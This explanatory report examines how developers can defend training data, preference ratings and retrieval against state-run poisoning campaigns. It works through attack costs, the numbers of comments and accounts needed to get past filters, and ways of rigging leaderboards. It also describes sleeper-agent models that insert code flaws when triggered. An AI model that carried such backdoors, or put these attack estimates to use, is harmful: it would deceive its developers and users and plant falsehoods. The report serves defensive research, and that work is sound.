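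Quality rules are good at catching nonsense. TildeOpen's, for example, reject a document with fewer than 50 words or one in which punctuation makes up more than 8 per cent of the characters. A competent editorial from a state news agency easily passes such rules. Harmful training data can also pass a more sophisticated safety screen, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

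### Hashes, signatures and snapshot times

The fullest official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025). The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, wrote it with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it also applies to those who collect data and train models.

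The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes as a defence against attackers who buy expired domains. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The publisher of a dataset lists the hash of each item, and anyone who later downloads an item recalculates its hash and discards the item if the two differ. The check takes little computing power, even for a large dataset. However, it also discards items that have changed innocently, such as an image that a site has resized, and it doesn't detect poison that was already there when the publisher calculated the hash.

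Digital signatures extend this protection to the developer's own storage. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and a log that nobody can rewrite records it. Before each training run, staff check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they stop the run and look for the alteration. This would expose an intruder who slipped documents into a finished corpus. A corrupt employee could still sign a bad change with a valid key, but anyone who read the log would see who had signed it.

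For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Random order works by making the attacker guess. If a false sentence survives for a time $s$ before an editor removes it, and the copying program may reach the article at any moment in a period of length $W$, the chance of capturing the sentence is roughly

$$\frac{s}{W}$$

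A sentence that stays up for 30 minutes would have about a 2 per cent chance of being copied if the copying took a day. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could usually predict the moment of copying to within half an hour, which gives a much higher chance. The agencies acknowledge that reviewing edits works only if reviewers recognise the bad ones, and that subtle changes may look valid.

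None of this helps much with a general web crawl, because nobody has approved an original version of each page to compare with the copy. For crawls, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting what many websites repeat, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. That is reasonable for photo captions but could backfire badly for political text. Trusting repetition would rank Chinese state wording, which many sites have copied, above a single investigation by an independent reporter.

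When poisoned examples are few, the agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues have undermined this advice, because clean data did not dilute one backdoor and strengthened another.

The agencies say that after a system's release, gradual changes in its performance are more likely to come from ordinary drift in its data, and abrupt changes from an attack. The effects of a state publishing steadily for years would look like drift. The agencies call the filtering of malicious data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe exact methods. They also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

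### Comments and records of origin

Most web corpora store an article and its comments as one block of text. Graf and colleagues propose software that recognises the comment section and either drops it or filters it separately. Dropping it would block the attack they studied but also remove a lot of ordinary conversation. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to find text that strangers have added. An attacker could avoid the comparison by commenting on new articles, which have no earlier snapshot. Graf and colleagues have not tested any of these ideas.

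Website owners could provide some of the defence. WordPress, a program for running websites, powers 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments in the team's sample. All three of the researchers' automated posting methods worked on a private copy they set up with default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. A stricter default might therefore protect many sites, though most sites already seem to require an account to comment.

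Provenance records track a document from its source through every later change. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed database. They also recommend content credentials, which attach signed information to a file about who made it and how it was edited, but they point out that credentials don't show whether the content is true. A state news agency could attach accurate credentials to all its propaganda. Provenance records name the site where the crawler found a text, but the wording may have originated elsewhere.

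Provenance records are most useful after someone exposes an operation. If Meta publishes a list of the operation's web addresses, a developer with good records can count the documents that came from them, identify which models were trained on those documents and exclude them from the next model's training data. Without such records, the developer would have to search trillions of tokens for text that may have changed before it reached the dataset.

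### Searching a trained model for backdoors

A developer can look for the effects of poison that has already reached a model. Later tuning removes some of these effects, mostly planted preferences, but is unreliable against triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

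Anthropic researchers then built a detector from the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity once while a model answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and once while it answered no, and used the difference between the two recordings as the detector. It separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that did not, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50. It takes little enough computation to run on every answer. But it detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't establish before release that a model has no backdoor. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and one that arrived through web text might produce different internal activity.

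Finding an unknown trigger is harder. In a 2024 competition that Rando and Tramèr helped to organise, teams searched five poisoned chatbots for phrases that switched off their refusals. The winning team compared how the five models represented each token, because tokens in a trigger had changed more than others. A developer with one suspect model has no differently poisoned versions to compare it with, and may not know what behaviour to search for.

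These methods don't apply to a belief shift, because it has no trigger. The nearest equivalent is to ask a model the same political question in many languages and look for unexplained differences, as Waight and colleagues did. That can reveal a political lean, but not who caused it or which documents to remove.

### Limits on accounts

With feedback, the developer can make the attacker pay for each account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of rigging Chatbot Arena, the public ranking of language models:

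$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts or votes the attacker submits, $m$ is the number each account may submit, and $c_{\text{account}}$ and $c_{\text{action}}$ are the prices of one account and one submission. The last term is the cost of building a program to recognise which model wrote an answer, which the researchers put at $440. Without defences, this would be almost all of the attacker's total cost.

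Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 prompts in their simulation. If the site allowed ten prompts per account and each account cost 50 cents, the attacker would need 20,600 accounts, costing about $10,300. Requiring a new prompt every time would cost the attacker far more, because the researchers assumed that the attacker would have to retrain the recognition program for each one at about $2.20, or roughly $453,000 in total. Even that is less than a twentieth of the budget of a leading state operation on RAND's scale. The attacker may also be able to avoid retraining, because Min and colleagues built a classifier that could identify models from prompts it had not seen in training. On the real site, it correctly identified each of three models between 22 and 30 times out of 30.

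A leaderboard site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. The test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast an account's series of votes, and flags the account if fewer than 1 per cent of simulated users have voting patterns as unlikely. It caught attackers who voted at random when their own model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those contests. The researchers' solution was to publish a slightly wrong ranking, so that anyone following it would copy the errors. Larger errors caught more attackers but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

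Strict limits on votes per account can weaken tests for unusual behaviour. The attacker has to spread the votes over thousands of accounts, and ten votes from one account are too few to show that it is unusual. The developer then has to look for groups of accounts that act together, as Facebook does.

Another long-established approach is to weight votes by an account's history, so that new accounts count for little and those whose past votes were sensible count for more. This would weaken an attack that used newly registered accounts. But a state can wait for its accounts to age, or buy accounts that are already months old. The people who hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" also gained their victims' good reputations.

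Careless users complicate these defences. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a random vote often looks the same as an honest vote between two similar answers. It suggests measures such as comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, and asking voters to explain their choice. Asking for explanations would deter careless voters, but an attacker could generate thousands of them with a language model.

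### What Chatbot Arena adopted

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-documented case of a feedback service adding such defences. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* lists Sybil attacks as a concern and promises statistical checks and optional logins. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that by January 2025 the site had bot protection, limits on voting speed and detection of malicious users.

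According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site strengthened two filters in July 2025. One caps the number of votes kept for each of the most common prompts, such as greetings, and discards about 10 per cent of all votes. The other uses a language model to find conversations in which a user tried to make a model reveal its name, and discards just under 4 per cent. In September 2025 Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes.

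These changes follow the researchers' advice fairly closely, but the percentages don't measure how well the changes stop an attack, because most people who type a common greeting are not trying to rig the vote. Arena describes the abnormal voters as people who vote arbitrarily, but doesn't say how many there were or estimate how many belonged to a coordinated group.

Filtering votes also leaves other ways to influence a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if every vote is genuine. Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its public release.

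The site has also had to choose between openness and security, because outsiders need to see the votes to check a ranking, but attackers can use the same votes to rehearse attacks. Under its older policy, the site promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Under the policy published in April (Arena, 2026), it commits to releasing only a fraction of its data.

### Training that tolerates false labels

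A developer can also assume that some false ratings will get through and choose a training method that limits their effect. Most such methods expect honest mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation in which each label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, typically between 5 and 20 per cent. If $L(a,b)$ is the usual training loss when answer $a$ is marked as better than $b$, the corrected loss is

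$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(a,b) - \epsilon\,L(b,a)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This removes the bias from random errors on average, but an attacker's errors are not random. Suppose a group of accounts has reversed every label about one massacre, while the developer assumes an error rate of 10 per cent. The formula multiplies the loss for the false preference by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the true one, so the model learns the false preference slightly faster than it would without the correction.

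Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a method for deliberate reversals. It gives each pair of answers a score for how much damage a false label could do:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i,a_i)-\psi(x_i,b_i)\rVert$$

The function $\psi$ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, so a pair of answers gets a high score when the two are very different. Swapping the label does not change the score, so an attacker can't hide a pair by reversing its label. The developer chooses $K$, the largest number of false labels they expect, and drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores before training. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

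The researchers proved a limit on the remaining harm. At any point in training, the direction in which the attacked data pushes the model differs from the direction in which clean data would push it by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs that remain, and $B$ is the error from throwing good data away. With 150,000 pairs and 7,500 false labels, the second term is about 5 per cent of $\delta$. In tests on three public datasets, dropping pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-scoring ones.

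The drawback of $B$ is that it can exclude pairs with very different answers, which are often the most informative. A frank account of a massacre and an evasive one may differ so much that the method drops the comparison, and the model then learns nothing from honest raters' votes on it either. The developer also has to guess $K$. The proof covers a simplified kind of model, and the experiments on other models used only small networks. The method assumes that the attacker reverses existing labels, so it does not address invented records or honest votes on carefully chosen questions.

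In a companion paper, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated when an attack must fail. They start from the model that the attacker wants and measure how strongly the clean data would pull it back during training. If that pull has size $g$, the attacker has to reverse at least

$$\frac{g}{2\beta}$$

labels, because each reversal can cancel only $2\beta$ of it. A planted answer is therefore expensive when many honest comparisons contradict it and cheap when few bear on the subject, which is the same weakness as a data void in search. The result covers only the simplified kind of model.

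They also cite a theoretical finding that an attacker who adds records needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues found instead that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. The findings are probably compatible, since the theory concerns steering a model's behaviour as a whole, while Hillel and colleagues planted single claims that the other ratings did not contradict.

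### Delays and tests before release

A developer can hold ratings for a few weeks before training on them, and delete any that came from accounts found to be fake during that time. The delay also slows down attackers who submit several batches and wait to see which one works. The delay's value depends on how quickly someone finds the fake accounts. Nearly all the fake accounts that NATO's research centre reported to platforms in 2019 were still active three weeks later, so a three-week delay would have caught very few of them.

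The last check is to question the new model before releasing it. The developer needs questions about the subjects an attacker might choose, and has to keep them secret, because a general test can miss a planted falsehood. When Hillel and colleagues wrote poisoned records themselves, the tuned model chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of two-option questions, while its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Comparing the old and new models' answers to thousands of political questions in dozens of languages would cost little, since a language model can do the first reading. People who know the subjects would still have to decide whether a changed answer was planted or a correction.

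### Defences at the moment of answering

Source ratings are the most common defence for chatbots that search the web. The search tool excludes or demotes the sites that a company such as NewsGuard rates lowest. In the one small trial of an exclusion list, the chatbot's sources changed but its answers did not clearly improve. New domains also have no rating. Allowing unrated sites lets a propagandist keep buying new domains to avoid a low rating, but excluding them may mean that no chatbot cites an honest local newspaper's new site for months.

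*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence against deliberate attacks on retrieval. The model answers separately from each retrieved passage and the system then combines the answers, so one planted page can affect only one of them. For many questions, the team could prove that a small number of bad passages would not change the result. The method takes more computing time, because the model reads each passage on its own, and it depends on most passages being accurate. If only Russian state media has mentioned a village, every passage may repeat the ministry's claim, and the combined answer will too.

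A chatbot could at least warn the user when a claim rests on a single source. It would have to count origins instead of pages, since twenty Pravda sites may all have copied one TASS report. Software that compares wording can group such copies, though translation and paraphrase make this harder. Many true stories also start with a single source, so users would see the warning on those too and might learn to ignore it. Nobody appears to have published a test of these warnings against an attacker who supplies several apparently independent sources.

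The remaining option is to publish reliable material where little exists. Fact-checks help chatbots that search and may also improve later models, but they usually appear after the falsehood, whereas routine reporting can appear before it. In Hausa, a West African language, outlets that Li and colleagues classed as independent supply about 97 per cent of the state media pages in the corpus, so it contains plenty of text to counter government claims. That took years of paid journalism in a language that many publishers ignore. Reporting scales poorly against invented scandals, because a propagandist can make one up faster than a reporter can investigate it. Unlike blocking, it deletes nothing, but a government that pays for it should expect readers to ask whether it is propaganda too.

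### What standards bodies and developers have disclosed

The American standards agency NIST published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, which gives developers a common vocabulary. It also lists known countermeasures and their limitations, but does not establish that any of them would withstand an attack by a state.

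Companies have disclosed more about what they filter than about how well the filters work against an opponent. Meta, for example, has blocked the Pravda sites but has not said how much planted text still gets through. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release checks and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch. These measures would help against a planted bias only if the checks included a test for that bias.

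In August 2025, Anthropic reported comparing models trained with and without a filter that removed information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Filtering cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge by about a third, with no significant loss on other tasks. Nobody had planted the harmful data, so nobody was rewriting it to get past the filter. The same comparison could show whether removing propaganda changes a model's answers, but no leading developer has published one for propaganda.

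## What platform-level success would mean for data poisoning

No leading AI developer has published how much planted text its filters stop, but the best platform defences suggest what a very good filter might achieve. Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 per cent of unwanted mail, and Twitter once suspended about 95 per cent of the accounts registered by 27 account sellers. The estimates below show how much planted text would still get through if a developer added an equally effective filter to the ones it ordinarily uses.

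### A backdoor planted through comments

The number of planted documents that end up in the corpus is

$$\text{survivors} = \text{attempts} \times \text{inclusion probability} \times \text{share the extra filter misses}$$

Graf and colleagues put the inclusion probability for comments at 0.13 per cent. If an attacker makes a million attempts and the extra filter catches 99 per cent of the comments that would otherwise be included, about 13 survive. Getting 250 documents through, the number that created a simple backdoor, would take about 19 million attempts.

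These figures make the filter look stronger than it is, because they count every page tried as an attempt and only 3.4 per cent of pages have comments. A program can easily skip the others. About 4 per cent of the comments an attacker posts would reach the corpus, and the extra filter would leave about 395 of every million posted, which is more than enough. The table gives the same calculation for other filters, at five euro cents per comment, the going rate for fake comments on social media.

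| Extra filter stops | Left from a million posted comments | Posted comments needed for 250 | Pages to try | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39,500 | 6,300 | 190,000 | €320 |
| 90% | 3,950 | 63,000 | 1.9 million | €3,200 |
| 99% | 395 | 630,000 | 19 million | €32,000 |
| 99.9% | 40 | 6.3 million | 190 million | €320,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 63 million | 1.9 billion | €3.2 million |

A leading state operation, with up to $10 million on RAND's scale, could afford every row of the table, but it would run out of pages before it ran out of money. A Common Crawl snapshot of two billion pages contains about 68 million with comments, and only about 15 million of those accept comments from people without an account. If a filter stopped 99.9 per cent of the attacker's comments, the attacker would have to post on roughly 40 per cent of these open pages, and site owners would probably notice.

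The estimate favours the attacker by assuming that the number of documents matters rather than the amount of text. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were more than 30 times as long as these comments. If the amount of text matters instead, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and, with a 99 per cent filter, would have to post 21 million. Harder behaviours would probably need more. The strongest results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* came from about 500,000 documents. Getting that many past a 99 per cent filter would take more than a billion comments.

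The calculation also assumes that the filter checks each comment separately, so about 395 of a million comments get through every time and the attack succeeds. Suppose instead that the developer looks for whole campaigns, as Meta does, and misses one in a hundred. The average number of comments that get through is the same, but out of every 100 campaigns, on average, 99 leave nothing and one leaves all 39,500. Each campaign's chance of success falls from near certainty to 1 per cent. A state could respond by running 100 separate campaigns, which would give at least one a 63 per cent chance of getting through, but only if finding one did not help the developer find the others.

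### A belief shift planted through articles

For a belief shift, suppose that the corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, somewhat more than Olmo 3's, and that a planted article contains 500. The number of articles needed to make up a given share of the corpus is

$$\text{articles} = \frac{\text{share} \times 10^{13}}{500}$$

Graf and colleagues tested doses from 0.001 per cent, which takes 200,000 articles, to 0.1 per cent, which takes 20 million.

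The Pravda network's estimated output of 3.6 million articles a year is 18 times the lower figure and about a sixth of the higher one. But DFRLab found only 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a fifth of the lower figure, and perhaps 2,900 of them would pass ordinary filters. DFRLab also found that the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was copying them, so writing more articles would do little for the network unless the crawler also visited more often.

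At that survival rate, the network would need about 2.8 million archived pages to get 200,000 articles into the corpus. An extra filter that caught 99 per cent of its articles would raise this to 280 million pages, or 77 years of the network's output. If a belief shift depends on the poisoned share of the whole corpus, a filter as good as the best platform defences would probably prevent it.

The answer is very different if the shift depends on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the corpus. In one of Graf and colleagues' models, about 284,000 tokens produced a lean of 11 points before tuning. That is fewer than 600 articles, and the 2,900 Pravda pages would exceed it several times over. Those tokens made up 0.001 per cent of that model's corpus, and the same share of the larger corpus would take 200,000 articles. The two requirements differ by a factor of about 350, and no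 published experiment has shown which assumption is right. Both estimates refer to the lean before tuning, which removed most of it in the larger models.

Deduplication adds a smaller uncertainty. The corpora that Li and colleagues searched are deduplicated within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stays online can count several times. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would reduce their 118 million state media articles to 58 million. A developer who trains on such a corpus without doing this would therefore give a state's long-lived pages about twice the weight, on average.

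### Why one subject can be much worse

A share of the whole corpus can also hide a very large share of the text on one subject. If $P$ planted articles and $H$ honest articles on a subject survive filtering, the planted share is

$$\frac{P}{P+H}$$

If 1,000 honest articles discuss the islands that the invented republic of Norvania claims, and 3,000 Norvanian articles survive, three quarters of the articles on the subject are Norvanian. Those 3,000 articles still make up only 0.000015 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

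Chinese state text is also concentrated in certain subjects, and on a large scale. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent of all Chinese documents to it, but up to 23.98 per cent of those that named particular leaders or institutions. The poison in the experiments by Graf and colleagues was probably concentrated too, because all of it in each run compared the same two companies, which ordinary web pages seldom do. Their lowest dose was a tiny share of the corpus but may have been a large share of the text that compared Citroën with Renault, though they did not measure this.

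Small languages are exposed for the same reason. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the text available in them. State media already supplies 8.3 per cent of Turkmen pages without any deliberate poisoning. Under the formula, defenders can also add honest text as well as filter. Another 1,000 honest articles about the islands would cut Norvania's share from 75 to 60 per cent, though it is untested whether a model's answers would change with that share.

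### A false claim planted through ratings

The third estimate starts from the 100 poisoned ratings that Hillel and colleagues mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. If the developer accepts at most five ratings from each account, the attacker needs 20 accounts. If success depends on the share of ratings that are poisoned rather than their number, the attacker would have to keep that share at about 1 per cent. For a chatbot that collected 10 million ratings, the attacker would need 100,000 poisoned ones from 20,000 accounts.

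The table prices both cases using figures on the cost of passing a text-message check from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Price used | Per account | 20 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, world average | $0.08 | $1.60 | $1,600 |
| United States, average across platforms | $0.26 | $5.20 | $5,200 |
| WhatsApp, world average | $1.02 | $20.40 | $20,400 |
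| Japan, average across platforms | $4.93 | $98.60 | $98,600 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked only 21 per cent of the time, while another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time. If buyers also had to pay for failed attempts, the 21 per cent rate would raise the highest figure in the table to about $470,000, less than a twentieth of a leading state operation's $10 million budget. Each working account would have to cost $500 in the larger case and $500,000 in the smaller one to use up that budget. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

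Even these prices may not apply to a state, because the Cambridge team says state actors often use their own infrastructure. A phone check is still useful because it leaves traces. For example, many platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers because the numbers carry data identifying the companies that issue them.

The cap of five ratings matters mainly because it forces the attacker to coordinate accounts, and a developer can look for that coordination. But a group of 20 accounts is far smaller than the groups Facebook's SynchroTrap found in one month, which averaged about 1,700 accounts. A detector tuned to find 20 people who agree about an obscure subject would also flag many honest users.

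The main protection in this case is that the attack works poorly on open questions. Hillel and colleagues needed 5,000 poisoned ratings, half of the dataset, to plant claims in 16 per cent of the answers to those questions. Under the same cap, submitting that many ratings would take 1,000 accounts, at a total cost of between $80 and about $4,900. An attacker could afford that but would have difficulty supplying half of all the ratings, unless it only had to outnumber honest users on one neglected subject.

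### How much a defender can afford to miss

The comparison with platforms is weakest for simple backdoors. Facebook can function with an estimated 3 per cent of its users fake because an unnoticed fake account does little harm, but a few hundred unnoticed documents may be enough to create a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document. Its most effective poison was also ordinary-looking prose, with no odd format for a filter to recognise.

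The comparison works well for general damage, because Halder and colleagues found that the harm grows with the poisoned share of the data. A developer who misses a few thousand poisoned documents in a corpus of billions can ignore the harm, much as an email service can ignore a few stray advertisements. Whether the comparison also applies to belief shifts depends on whether they are driven by the share of poisoned documents or the number.

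### Deleting a post and correcting a model

A platform can delete a post in seconds, but a developer cannot undo harmful text's effect on a model's weights as easily. DFRLab goes too far in arguing that the only fix is a full retrain and in describing the attacker's reward as "permanent compromise". Further training on clean data weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors and most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. A developer can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, although this would not help if both versions learned from the same poisoned corpus.

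Defenders can also limit what a poisoned model does without repairing it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These checks work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They don't protect against a biased answer about a disputed border, which is only text and may look reasonable. Deleting a post from a platform has a similar limit, since it doesn't change the minds of people who have already read it.

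On balance this difference favours the attacker, but less than DFRLab suggests. It matters most when the developer never learns of the attack, because the same planted documents can then pass into the corpus for its next model and into the corpora of other developers who use the same archive.

### The attacker's long wait

Planting text for pretraining gives slower and less certain feedback than posting on social media, where someone can count the likes within an hour and try different wording the same afternoon. Whoever plants the text has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and may still be unable to tell whether it had any effect. DFRLab could not test for articles from the Pravda network because the model it used was older than most of them, and the network's operators would find it just as hard to measure their own success.

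A state can shorten the wait by testing its poison in advance. Testing text against published filters brought Graf and colleagues little benefit, but a well-funded attacker could also train test models. A $10 million budget would pay for three training runs like Olmo 3's at market price. These tests would show whether the poison worked on a similar model, but not whether a company with secret data and filters had let it through. Keeping filters secret therefore helps defenders somewhat, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

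The delay gives the defender time as well. A platform has to judge a post while people are reading it, but a developer can use current knowledge to screen text that a crawler copied two years ago. Souly and colleagues likewise note that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. For example, French officials exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, and that November, Common Crawl held only 37 articles from its English-language site. A developer who followed the network's new domains could have excluded nearly all of the 40,000 pages that accumulated over the next year.

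Retrieval gives the defender no such advantage. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, even though the title refers to training data. An attacker who targets search can therefore test and revise almost as quickly as a spammer. The defender can respond just as quickly by blocking the page, so this contest looks much more like the one on platforms.

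### The freedom to choose data

AI developers have a large advantage over platforms because they don't have to train on any particular stranger's comment, whereas Facebook has no product unless it lets strangers join and post. A developer can drop every comment section, ignore domains registered in the past year, or refuse to learn facts from thumbs up and thumbs down. It can also accept many more false alarms than a platform can, because wrongly excluding an honest blogger from a corpus does the blogger less harm than closing their account would.

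Wrongly discarding 10 per cent of honest messages would be intolerable in an email filter, but losing 10 per cent of honest pages might be acceptable in a training corpus, since its ordinary filters already discard most of the web. This is probably the best reason to think that a developer could filter out more than 99 per cent of poisoned comments. Removing all comments, honest or not, would nearly stop poisoning by this route, though the software would miss any comments it failed to recognise as such.

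Developers have less of an advantage when planted text looks like the material they want. Choosing sources carefully would not keep out most Chinese state wording, for example, because most of it appears on pages the state does not run. Developers also have less text to spare in small languages. Companies that publish their data and tools make them easier for attackers to study. Graf and colleagues raise this concern about open models, though it is unclear how much an attacker would gain.

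Developers also know less than platforms do about who wrote the text, so the whole-campaign filter described above would be hardest to build for developers, although it would help most there. Platforms could narrow this gap by sharing the web addresses of operations they uncover, as Meta already does.

### Disagreements about the size of the threat

Published assessments of the threat differ widely. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats from generative AI, calls poisoning at web scale practical, citing the 250-document result and the low cost of poisoning an image collection. DFRLab considers it almost certain that Pravda pages will skew future models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* expects leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the small ones it tested, because attack success was still rising with model size.

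*LLMs grooming or data voids* argues, by contrast, that Russian propaganda is unlikely to reach many chatbot users, because few will ask questions narrow enough to bring up planted text, and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail too. It also warns that exaggerating the threat could make readers trust reliable news less or support repressive laws. But it relies on 13 questions put to chatbots that could search the web, which provide little evidence about triggered backdoors, because ordinary questions would never reveal them.

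None of these works gives a probability that a state will succeed. The more alarming ones combine steps that researchers have tested only separately. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoor survived realistic tuning. Researchers did test that in the agent experiments, but they placed the poison directly in the corpus. Graf and colleagues followed comments through the filters and measured planted preferences in separate models. Nobody has published an experiment that follows the same poison from a public web page into a finished commercial model, partly because such an experiment could harm the model's users.
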